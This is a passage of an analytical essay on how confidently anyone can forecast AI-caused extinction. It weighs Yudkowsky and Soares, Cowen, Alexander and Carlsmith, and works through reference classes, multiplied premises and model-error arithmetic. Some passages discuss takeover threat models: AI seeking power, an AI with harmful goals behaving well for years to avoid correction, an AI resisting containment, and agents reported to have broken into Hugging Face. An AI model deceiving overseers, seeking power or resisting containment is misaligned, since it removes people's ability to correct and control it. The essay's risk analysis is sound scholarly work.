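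Others in the discussion replied that outcomes are often easier to predict than the paths to them. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can predict the minute in which it will decay, but the chance that it survives for an hour is 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. However, this prediction relies on a half-life that physicists have measured and that no government can change.

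Another reply was that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 although they cannot forecast the weather two months ahead. This example supports Barnett more than the people who used it, because the climate of 2100 depends heavily on policy even though the physics is well understood. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that the world would be about 1.4°C warmer at the end of the century than in the late nineteenth century if emissions were very low, and about 4.4°C warmer if they were very high.

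Another criticism in the same discussion was that a good theory of how something will end usually also predicts some of what happens before then. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month, and other astronomers can check. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the most important change happens only when an AI becomes strong enough to defeat humanity, so earlier systems might look harmless. That could be true, but it would leave much less evidence that could support their theory.

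Some of the theory's predictions can be tested now. If training often produces unintended goals, developers should see capable systems do things nobody asked for, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did. That incident makes the premise about training more probable, and perhaps also the premise about gaining resources. It is much weaker evidence about whether people would lose to a superintelligence, because OpenAI could still stop and change its training.

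### Long arguments from new concepts

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, calls the book's case "a daisy chain of thought experiments". That description alone doesn't refute the case, because a thought experiment can be a good argument. But a chain of reasoning deserves less trust if its main concepts are new and untested.

Land taxes show how this can go wrong. Many economists have argued that a tax on the value of land is unusually efficient because nobody can respond by making less land. But to collect the tax, officials have to separate the value of the land from that of the buildings on it and the improvements around it, and mistakes can discourage people from building. Assessors need a more precise definition of "value" than the argument did. Words such as "goal", "aligned" and "more intelligent" could cause similar trouble,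 since nobody has measured what they describe in a superintelligence.

The arguments for disaster have also changed over time. The researcher Ben Garfinkel, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, recalls that the classic versions usually began with a very sudden leap in AI ability, which many researchers no longer expect. In the mid-2010s Yudkowsky also emphasised a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which states that anyone whose choices obey certain rules of consistency acts as if trying to maximise a single quantity. Critics pointed out that the theorem does not specify the quantity, so an AI could satisfy the rules without any ambition to change the world.

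A commenter on Garfinkel's essay denies that the basic argument needed a sudden leap, and says the theorem is suggestive even if it proves little on its own. People can reasonably keep a conclusion after one argument for it fails, if others remain. But Garfinkel's criticism is about confidence. Yudkowsky remembers putting the chance of disaster at around 50% when he relied on the earlier arguments, and Garfinkel thinks those arguments had gaps too large to justify such a high estimate.

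The people who study an argument are also not a random sample. Someone who thinks AI extinction is absurd will probably not spend ten years writing rebuttals, while someone who finds it plausible might make a career of studying it. The published case for disaster may therefore be better developed than the case against, even if the evidence is balanced. This is a reason to move away from extreme confidence, but it doesn't show how far. It is also not a reason to expect safety. Quirk stresses that a reader who cannot judge the book's argument should at least see that a good outcome is not easy to predict either.

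More premises also mean more places where an argument can fail, though people disagree about whether to multiply the probabilities of the premises together.

### What the condition about current methods leaves open

The book's title leaves out an important condition. Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict that everyone will die whatever people do. They predict what will happen if someone builds superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding, and they propose an international treaty to prevent it. Suppose a reader accepts a 99% chance of extinction under that condition, but thinks governments are as likely as not to prevent it from arising. The chance of extinction by this route is then

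0.5 × 99% ≈ 50%.

The condition makes the claim easier to defend but harder to test. If developers changed how they train AI and people survived, Yudkowsky and Soares could say the new method was not enough like the old one. To avoid this problem, they would need to specify in advance which changes would put a method outside the condition. A method that let developers inspect and set an AI's goals would clearly fall outside the condition, but it is unclear whether better training data or more readable reasoning would.

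Barrett and colleagues point out that the book's framing leaves out other kinds of training that might produce safer systems, as well as catastrophes caused by AI short of superintelligence, including those resulting from human malice. They add that the case for a treaty needs two further claims, which the book argues less fully: that a treaty is the best way to prevent disaster, and that governments must agree to it now. They suspect that nobody could completely dismiss all the significant objections to the book's argument. But a government can have reason to prevent a disaster without being certain it will happen, so the case for caution can hold even if some objections defeat the claim that disaster is nearly certain.

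### The 1999 forecast

Yudkowsky had predicted an endpoint before. In an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty, he wrote that civilisation would keep changing "until we either create superintelligence, or wipe ourselves out". Garfinkel quotes the passage. Yudkowsky called these outcomes "attractors", meaning states that the world would not leave once it reached them. He thought the world would reach one of them even if it took a billion years.

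In the essay, Yudkowsky also guessed when molecular manufacturing would arrive. He recalled a graph of the smallest objects people could manipulate, which suggested about 2035. He thought this was too late because researchers had already moved single atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope. He believed Drexler was then suggesting 2013, and his own guess was "no later than 2010". He was wrong, and sixteen years after that date researchers are still learning to place a few carbon atoms reliably.

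He made a separate claim about extinction, writing of "the virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" if molecular manufacturing came before superintelligence. In a mailing list message the same year, he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and thought 2020 was the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself beyond human level.

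The missed date does not refute the claim about misuse, since nobody has built the technology. Nor does it refute the claim that civilisation must end in one of two ways, which had no deadline. But that claim is much less informative than it sounds. Suppose that each year the chance of reaching superintelligence is *a* and the chance of extinction before then is *b*, and that these small chances stay the same. One of the two will eventually happen, and the probability that it is extinction is

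*b* / (*a* + *b*).

| Yearly chance of superintelligence | Yearly chance of extinction | Extinction comes first | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 33% | 33 years |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 33% | 333 years |
| 1% | 2% | 67% | 33 years |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 99 years |

Civilisation is certain to reach one of the two ends in all four rows, but the chance of extinction ranges from 1% to 67%. To get a 70% chance of extinction from this model, Yudkowsky would have needed to believe that extinction was more than twice as likely as superintelligence in any given year. The argument about attractors gave no reason to believe this. The relative likelihood of the two depended on how quickly each technology would develop and how people would use it.

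The yearly chances can also change when people respond to a danger. The British writer and physicist C. P. Snow said in 1960 that if enough countries made enough nuclear weapons, it was statistically certain that some would explode through accident, folly or madness. He expected this within ten years. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century and more than 99% over five centuries. But no nuclear weapon has exploded in war or by accident since Snow spoke, partly because governments added safeguards and limited how many countries had the weapons, and perhaps partly through luck.

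The list of possible ends may also be incomplete. Governments might keep both technologies under control for a very long time, an outcome that is neither superintelligence nor extinction. Yudkowsky now campaigns for a treaty that would create something like this, at least temporarily.

He has also changed his mind about the consequences of superintelligence. In 1999 he saw it as the way to survive nanotechnology, and in 2000 his institute said an AI of its own design would be friendly to people. He now thinks a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Someone who accepted his two endpoints in 1999 could therefore have been right about where civilisation was heading but wrong about whether people would survive.

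Because he expected a nanotechnology war so soon, he favoured building superintelligence as fast as possible and wrote that he could not be "picky" about what kind. If he had expected molecular manufacturing in 2060, he could have allowed decades to study whether the AI was safe. Even a correct prediction of the endpoint can therefore be a poor guide to action, because the best response often depends on how much time is left.

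### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Garfinkel uses the 1999 forecast as evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement. In both 1999 and recent years, Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon cause human extinction. Yudkowsky had already thought hard about the subject in 1999, and Garfinkel does not consider twenty especially young. Garfinkel admits that he deliberately chose bad predictions and that a full list would look better. He himself put the chance that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

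One of Garfinkel's critics compared holding Yudkowsky's early predictions against him to judging someone by an old school essay. Yudkowsky's website tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name. Many people held foolish opinions at that age, and he is unusual mainly because he published his. Another commenter answered that disowning a prediction does not remove it from a forecaster's record. But the record matters less if the forecaster has since corrected the habit that caused the mistake.

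Yudkowsky (2021) discusses the old forecast in an imaginary dialogue in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He mocks his younger self for naming dates without a range of probabilities, but says that hardly anyone gave such ranges in 1999. He also thinks it was better to be plainly wrong, and to notice, than to hide behind a vague forecast. He acknowledges the error, but says more about the dates than about his confidence that extinction was likely.

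Another researcher told Garfinkel that people who make bold claims about new problems will get some of them wrong, and that Yudkowsky drew attention to the dangers of AI long before most researchers took them seriously. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky might be an unusually original thinker, but said this was no reason to give his probability estimates extra weight. Both points are reasonable, since a person can be good at finding a danger that others have missed and bad at estimating how likely it is.

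The 1999 forecast is one case, chosen because it failed, so it can lower confidence in Yudkowsky's estimates only a little. It has almost no bearing on the premises of the 2025 argument, which concern a different technology. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to give a date, which avoids the clearest mistake of 1999 but also makes their forecast harder to check, because the passage of time cannot prove it wrong as long as nobody builds a superintelligence.

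## The argument that nothing can be predicted, so there is little to fear

Yudkowsky and Soares think people can know that superintelligence would end in disaster without knowing how it would happen. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from much the same ignorance. In a March 2023 essay, which The Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, he argues that nobody can foresee AI's long-term effects, so predictions of extinction should not impress anyone much.

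### Fire, printing and AI

Cowen thinks most Americans alive today have never lived through a truly radical change in technology, and he expects AI to be one. He compares it mainly to the printing press, which helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler and, he suggests, contributed to Europe's religious wars. Nobody who saw the first presses had any real idea this would follow, and Cowen says the same of the people who first used fire or fossil fuels. He still thinks the world is better off with fire and printing.

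He concludes that the right attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism" and that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. On this view, extinction is a "distant" possibility, but so is any other specific future.

Cowen also explains why people who study the question often become so worried. A story in which everything ends is short and easy to tell, but nobody can describe in detail how a whole society would adapt to a new technology and carry on. He thinks people who keep arguing about the future therefore grow steadily more pessimistic and come to believe they can predict it. He says they should at some point remember Popper, who denied that anyone can predict the growth of knowledge, and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who stressed how little any central planner can know.

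He does not oppose safety research, and has funded some of it. But he thinks the old stability is ending whatever people do about AI, and that the United States should "take the plunge" instead of waiting for China to lead.

History only partly supports Cowen's argument. In 1487, thirty years before Martin Luther's protest began the Reformation, Pope Innocent VIII ordered printers to get the Church's approval for their books because he feared the books would spread heresy. In 1896, when people burned far less coal and oil than they do now, the chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6°C. Modern estimates are closer to 3°C. Each man identified a real effect but missed most of what followed, and people who warn about AI could be in a similar position. Cowen's examples also come from technologies that humanity survived, since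 nobody would have been left to write about one that it did not.

The 2022 forecasting tournament is some evidence against his claim about arguing, since months of debate hardly changed the AI experts' or the superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction.

Cowen makes broad predictions himself. *Thinking about Life with AI* (2023), an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, describes his targets as people who make broad judgements about whether these technologies are good or bad. Yet his own essay predicts that the good effects of AI will considerably outweigh the bad and that countries will not cooperate to control it. Cowen and Balwit (2025) wrote in *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?* that AI could bring an age of unprecedented flourishing. Cowen could answer that a broad tendency is easier to predict than a particular scenario. But extinction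 is also a broad outcome, which many different scenarios could produce.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander thinks people had already made this mistake about the timing of AI, when they assumed that an unknown date must be distant. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, so he also expected people to survive, but he objected to the reasoning and said he would still object if AI turned out to be harmless.

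The charge is slightly unfair, because Cowen expected serious disruption and never promised that things would be fine. But he did use uncertainty as a reason to give extinction little weight, and uncertainty alone doesn't justify that. Someone who learns that her reasoning about the risk was unreliable should usually lower her estimate if it was 95% and raise it if it was 0.1%.

Alexander could not work out the best version of Cowen's argument, so he tried three: that disasters of this kind are rare, that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes, and that people should ignore a danger until somebody proves it. He tested them on the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what it would do, and hardly anyone would find that reassuring.

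### Choosing a reference class

Forecasters who know little about a case often start with a reference class, the set of past cases from which they take an initial probability. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay by a sceptic, applies this method to human extinction. Insurers price a risk by how often it has happened before, and humanity has never died out, so the essay recommends an initial probability of zero.

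Alexander shows how easily someone can choose a different class. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since people began farming, and none has killed everyone. But by his count, a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, and each time the predecessor disappeared. The estimated risk is therefore near 0% if AI is classed with the inventions, but near 100% if it is classed with the species. He reports that members of the online forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and advise against playing.

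Even if both counts are right, neither justifies complete certainty. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that something will happen next time as

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2),

where *n* is the number of past cases and *s* is the number in which it happened.

| Reference class | Past cases | Disasters | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | 100 | 0 | 1% |
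| More intelligent successor species | 12 | 12 | 93% |

AI resembles the inventions in that people design it, sell it and can change it when it goes wrong. Unlike a printing press, it can make plans. The comparison with other species captures this difference, but the record is less grim than Alexander suggests. Fossils indicate that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* lived in the same part of Africa for hundreds of thousands of years, and many people today carry Neanderthal DNA.

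In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, had already found weaknesses in a similar comparison, in which AI would be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. He thinks it matters more that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people will control much of how they build AI.

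Anyone defending a reference class has to say which features of the past cases produced the outcome and show that the new case shares them. An insurer can group drivers by age because crash records show that age matters. People disagree about whether it matters more that humans build AI or that AI could outthink them, and counting past cases does not settle this.

A forecaster can still use both classes and give each a weight. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that AI is like other inventions and a 10% chance that it is like a successor species, her estimate is

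0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 93% ≈ 10%.

These weights are only an example, but they show how hard it is to reach a very low probability. To get below 2%, she would have to be about 99% sure that the successor species are irrelevant, and a radical agnostic has no basis for being so sure.

### Dividing the future into outcomes

Cowen's remark that every future is distant may mean that extinction is only one of very many possible futures. Alexander lists some ways the starship's visit could end. The aliens might want to study humans, buy uranium, convert people to their religion, or settle on Venus and ignore the Earth. He could keep adding harmless endings, and each would make the danger seem smaller without changing anything about the ship.

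The calculation relies on the principle of indifference, which gives *n* outcomes a probability of 1/*n* each when there is no reason to favour any of them. This works for dice because the six faces are physically alike. For AI, the probabilities depend on how someone chooses to list the outcomes.

| How someone divides the future | Outcomes with extinction | All outcomes | Chance of extinction |
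|---|---|---|---|
| Survival or extinction | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 99 kinds of survival, one of extinction | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 99 kinds of survival, 99 causes of extinction | 99 | 198 | 50% |
| One kind of survival, 99 causes of extinction | 99 | 100 | 99% |

Cowen may be right that every specific future is improbable, but we can't infer from this how likely extinction is. If there were a million equally likely futures and humanity died out in 100,000 of them, each future would have a one in a million chance of happening, but the chance of extinction would be 10%.

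Alexander's own rule fails the same test. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and his example is whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", two words he made up. Suppose every bloxor is exactly one of greeblic, flumic or dranic. Under Alexander's rule, someone who doesn't know what the words mean should give each of the three statements 50%, but these probabilities add up to 150%. The same thing happens with the statements that AI will kill everyone, that it will make everyone rich and that it will change very little.

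The rule still helps Alexander against Cowen. Someone who claims to know nothing but puts the risk at 1% must have got that figure from somewhere, and he should say where. But the rule does not support an estimate of 50% for AI, because nobody is as ignorant about AI as about bloxors. Alexander did not use it for his own estimate of 33%, which he says he reached after much thought.

### The burden of proof

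Alexander's last guess is that Cowen treats anything unproven as having no chance of being true. He compares this with the start of the coronavirus pandemic. As he tells it, doctors found no study showing that the virus spread between people and told the public to relax, although nobody had yet studied whether it did.

A lack of evidence counts against a claim only if somebody has looked where the evidence would probably be. Take a doctor who thought it equally likely that the virus did or did not spread between people. If a study with a 90% chance of detecting the spread found none, her probability should fall to

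(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

If nobody has studied a danger, its estimated probability should stay at 50%. Researchers have tested current AI models for dangerous behaviour, but no one has been able to test a superintelligence.

Cowen did say that the burden of proof lies with those who worry. According to the description of a podcast he announced in May 2023 (*My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*), he argues that they need a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state to avoid a risk that is far from certain. This is a reasonable position about policy, and it does not require the risk to be small. Similarly, jurors may acquit someone they believe is probably guilty, because they think convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one.

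Governments also assign the burden of proof differently in different fields. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, while in many countries an official who wants to ban a book has to show that it does harm. Whether AI should be treated more like medicines or books depends on which mistakes people most want to avoid.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) makes a more careful demand for proof in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He accepts that power would help an AI achieve many different goals, but argues that this does not show the AI would pursue power, because its other goals may conflict with doing so. Money would be useful to Thorstad, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the law. An AI that did seek some power might also stop well short of taking permanent control from humanity.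 The argument for catastrophe requires AI systems to seek that much power, and Thorstad finds that neither the leading informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems establish that they would.

Some of his evidence is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligence trying to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons, but a model that gives the right answer might not act on it.

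If Thorstad is right about the arguments, people who relied on them should lower their estimates. How far they should lower them depends on their other reasons, because a claim can be true even if nobody has yet given a good argument for it.

### Six premises and five routes

Cowen mocks a "nine-part argument" built on new concepts, and thinks long arguments make people gloomier. They can also do the opposite, because if a disaster requires every part of an argument to be true, adding parts makes the disaster look less likely.

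Carlsmith's report is the best-known example. He divides the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. People can afford to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
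3. It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems people use do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

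He gave the first three premises 65%, 80% and 40%, which multiply to 21%. His overall estimate was about 5%, which implies roughly a one in four chance that the other three would all hold if the first three did. He described the numbers as unstable and said readers should hold them very lightly. In May 2022, about a year after he made the report public, he raised the total to more than 10%.

Modest changes to the probability of each premise make a large difference to the result.

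| Probability of each premise | Probability that all six are true |
|---|---|
| 90% | 53% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 60% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 1.6% |

Two people can therefore both think every premise is more likely true than false, while one gives the conclusion a one in four chance and the other gives it less than one in twenty.

The calculation runs the other way if there are several routes to disaster and any one would be enough. With five independent routes that each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one disaster is

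1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

If the five routes all depended on the same weakness and always occurred together, the overall chance would be only 10%. Making one route less likely can also make another more likely. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) notes that restricting access to powerful AI may reduce some dangers but make it easier for a few people to concentrate power. If such a restriction cut the chance of one route from 10% to 5% but raised that of another from 10% to 20%, the overall chance would rise from 41% to about 45%.

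### Soares's objection

Soares thought Carlsmith's estimate of 5% was far too low and blamed the method. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he pointed out that people like to seem reasonably uncertain, so they give each step a probability near 50%. Multiplying *n* such probabilities pushes the answer towards 1 in 2*ⁿ*, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it came largely from the number of steps.

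His own answers show the effect on a small scale. His probabilities multiplied to 77% when he used a three-premise version of the argument and 69% when he used all six premises, although he was describing the same danger.

Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance of passing each stage, and a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination. After he had passed four stages, his chance of passing the other two was 25% by Silver's figures, but 74% according to prediction markets.

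Yudkowsky's main explanation is that people fail to imagine how much they would learn from the earlier steps. If Trump won the first four stages, he was probably a better candidate than Silver had thought, which also made the later stages easier. The same can happen with premises about AI. Take six premises that each have a 60% chance of being true. If they are unrelated, all six hold less than 5% of the time. But suppose that they depend on how competently people handle AI, that competence and incompetence are equally likely, and that each premise has a 30% chance if people are competent and a 90% chance if they are not. Each premise still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all six are true is

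0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 27%.

In this example, someone who had seen five of the premises come true should give the last one a probability of about 90%. If she still gives it 60%, she has not learned enough from the other five.

This is a good reason to check the probabilities, but not to stop multiplying them. The chance that several things all happen is always the chance of the first, times the chance of the next if the first happens, and so on. Carlsmith used probabilities of this kind, and warned in his report that people find it hard to imagine the earlier premises being true. He answered Soares that some claims really do have many parts, and that multiplying is right for them. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He thought the case for an AI catastrophe needed at least three separate claims: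 that the technology arrives, that making it safe is hard, and that people fail. He saw no obvious reason why the difficulty of making AI safe should depend on when it arrives. But he agreed with Soares that some premises were connected, and was considering a higher probability for the fifth.

Jeff Kaufman, a blogger, defended the method more generally in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), after Yudkowsky criticised his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that two examples were too few to show that the method usually fails. Companies use the method to estimate how many people who see an advertisement will buy something, and he says they do much better than by guessing the total.

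Soares also thought Carlsmith had picked the wrong outcome to divide into parts. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he argued that it is survival that requires many things to go right. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough, companies must be able to tell real solutions from false ones, and governments must not get in the way. He put the chance of ruin above 90%. He accepted that these requirements are connected, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their separate probabilities, but he thought they were connected mostly because people handle such problems badly.

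This argument has the same weakness in reverse. A commenter called titotal noticed that Soares did not list the assumption that an early AI with bad goals would defeat humanity. Carlsmith had made a related point about a shorter list, which Soares had offered as an illustration. It said that survival required enough time, a fairly easy technical problem and competent researchers, with probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. These multiply to 22.5%, but people might survive even if one of the three were missing. If they had a 30% chance of surviving whenever at least one was missing, the total would be

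0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3 ≈ 46%.

Forecasters can catch such mistakes by estimating disaster and survival separately, because the two must add up to 100%. If a forecaster gets 5% for disaster from one list and 22.5% for survival from another, at least one of the lists is badly wrong. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, made a simpler version of this check in the online discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He said that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to him a lot. That confidence may be justified, since people are rightly more than 95% sure of many things, but a low estimate needs evidence just as a high one does.

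Most of the gap between 5% and 77% comes from disagreement about individual claims and has little to do with multiplying probabilities. Soares gave a probability of 95% to the claim that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, while Carlsmith gave 40% to nearly the same claim.

### Trusting gradual correction

Cowen's essay makes more sense as advice about what kind of reasoning to trust. On this reading, people should not rely heavily on long arguments about machines nobody has built, and should expect to learn how to control AI by using it and fixing what goes wrong. This would explain why he supports safety research although he thinks nobody can foresee the future. Engineers made flying much safer this way, by investigating crashes and changing the aircraft, without a complete theory of what could go wrong.

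Carlsmith shares some of this distrust. He writes that detailed pictures of the future generally turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered, and that most of the people he talks to about AI are already worried about it. He says his estimate takes both points into account, though only roughly. Both are reasons to doubt a confident prediction of disaster or of success, since either prediction would need a long argument about machines nobody has built.

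Carlsmith also finds gradual correction plausible. He expects developers to try systems in limited settings, see what fails and withdraw them when necessary, whereas Soares tends to picture a single step after which a mistake is fatal. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 partly fit Carlsmith's expectation.

But Carlsmith describes several ways correction could fail. AI might improve too quickly for people to learn from each failure, and companies that use safer but costlier systems might lose out to competitors. A system with harmful long-term goals might also behave well for years because acting early would set those goals back more than it advanced them. People would then take its good behaviour as evidence that their methods worked.

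Carlsmith and Soares disagree about how the world would respond to a serious warning. Soares points to the coronavirus pandemic, which he thinks cost about 10 trillion dollars and still did not lead governments to stop risky research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith finds this example fairly compelling but recalls the strong reaction to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which did far less damage. He imagines an AI that kills 50 million people before anyone can stop it, and expects that governments would then ban research and might threaten to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares agrees that such a disaster might be enough, but thinks an AI able to do that much harm could probably kill everyone.

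Learning from mistakes also requires surviving them. Suppose that people need ten serious failures to learn how to control AI. If each failure has a 1% chance of being one from which humanity cannot recover, the chance that at least one of them is fatal is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%.

If the chance is 0.01% each time, the total is only about 0.1%. The chance was effectively zero for aircraft, because no crash could end humanity. Cowen would need a reason to think it is also tiny for AI, and earlier technologies are a limited guide. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to stop the people cleaning it, whereas an AI might try to stop people from containing it.

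## How confident anyone can be when the reasoning may be wrong

The case for near-certain disaster and Cowen's case for giving extinction little weight both rest on reasoning that could be wrong. Someone who accepts either argument should be less sure of its conclusion than the argument alone would suggest. How much less sure they should be depends on how likely the argument is to contain a serious mistake, and on how dangerous they would think the technology was if the argument were wrong.

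### The formula for model error

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is right only if the report's argument is sound. The scientists may have relied on a wrong theory, left out something important or slipped in the arithmetic. To allow for this possibility, called model error, a reader can calculate the probability of the catastrophe, X, as

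P(X) = P(X if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X if it is not) × P(not sound).

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the catastrophe would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. If the scientists refined their calculation and got one in a trillion instead, the total would hardly change. The same is true of an argument that a disaster is impossible, since it too could be mistaken.

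Model error lowers very high forecasts. Suppose an argument makes disaster 99% likely, but there is a 20% chance that it is flawed, and the risk would then be 10%. The total is

0.99 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 81%.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if there is a flaw | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| 1% | 20% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 42% |
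| 99% | 20% | 10% | 81% |
| 99% | 20% | 90% | 97% |

In the last row, doubting the argument makes little difference. A commenter on Richard Ngo's *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023) argued that someone who distrusts an argument for AI disaster falls back on whatever she believed without it, and that belief may not be reassuring.

The formula also shows how reliable an argument has to be to support a confident prediction. If the fallback risk is 10%, an argument that puts the risk of disaster at 99% keeps the overall risk above 95% only if the chance of a flaw is below about 4.5%. With the same fallback risk, an argument that puts the risk at 0.1% keeps the overall risk below 1% only if the chance of a flaw is below about 9%. Few arguments about machines that nobody has built are likely to be that reliable.

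### Where the two inputs come from

To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues started with retracted scientific papers. About 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database had been retracted. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if readers examined every journal as closely as the leading ones. They treated this range as a minimum for how often papers are flawed, because many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction.

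People also make mistakes in simple calculations. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1 or 2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

These figures are only a rough guide to how likely a particular argument is to be wrong. Many of the errors would not change a paper's conclusion, and a safety report may be checked far more thoroughly than an ordinary paper. But arguments about superintelligence rely on untested concepts, so their error rate could be much higher than that of papers about blood pressure.

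Ord and colleagues suggest judging the parts of an argument separately:

P(sound) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate if the theory is) × P(calculation is correct).

In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which produces heat underground. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If the theory, the model and the calculation are 99%, 95% and 99% likely to be right, the whole argument has a 93% chance of being sound.

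Even in careful physics, the chance of a mistake in the reasoning can be much larger than the risk being calculated. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory started a new particle collider in 2000, physicists considered whether it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the Earth into a different kind of matter. One analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk.

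The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published a paper pointing out a gap in the safety case. Physicists had been reassured that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth. But people can only live on a planet that has survived, so they would find the Earth intact even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the physicists' conclusion held up even though their argument was flawed.

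The chance that a safety argument is flawed is easier to estimate than the chance of disaster if it is. Ord and colleagues illustrated this with the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared would create a black hole. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the overall risk of it killing everyone would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues did not see how anyone could justify such a low figure without a further argument.

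The safety analysis gave three arguments, each covering a possible failure of the one before. The first gave several reasons why black holes would evaporate at once. The second was that if they did not, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, so natural collisions would already have revealed the danger. The third was a calculation that any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a billion. But they share some physics, so they are not fully independent.

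Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind this analysis, once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody can check an argument well enough to be that sure it is sound. People can know some very small probabilities, such as the chance of winning a lottery, because they have watched many draws and understand how the machine works.

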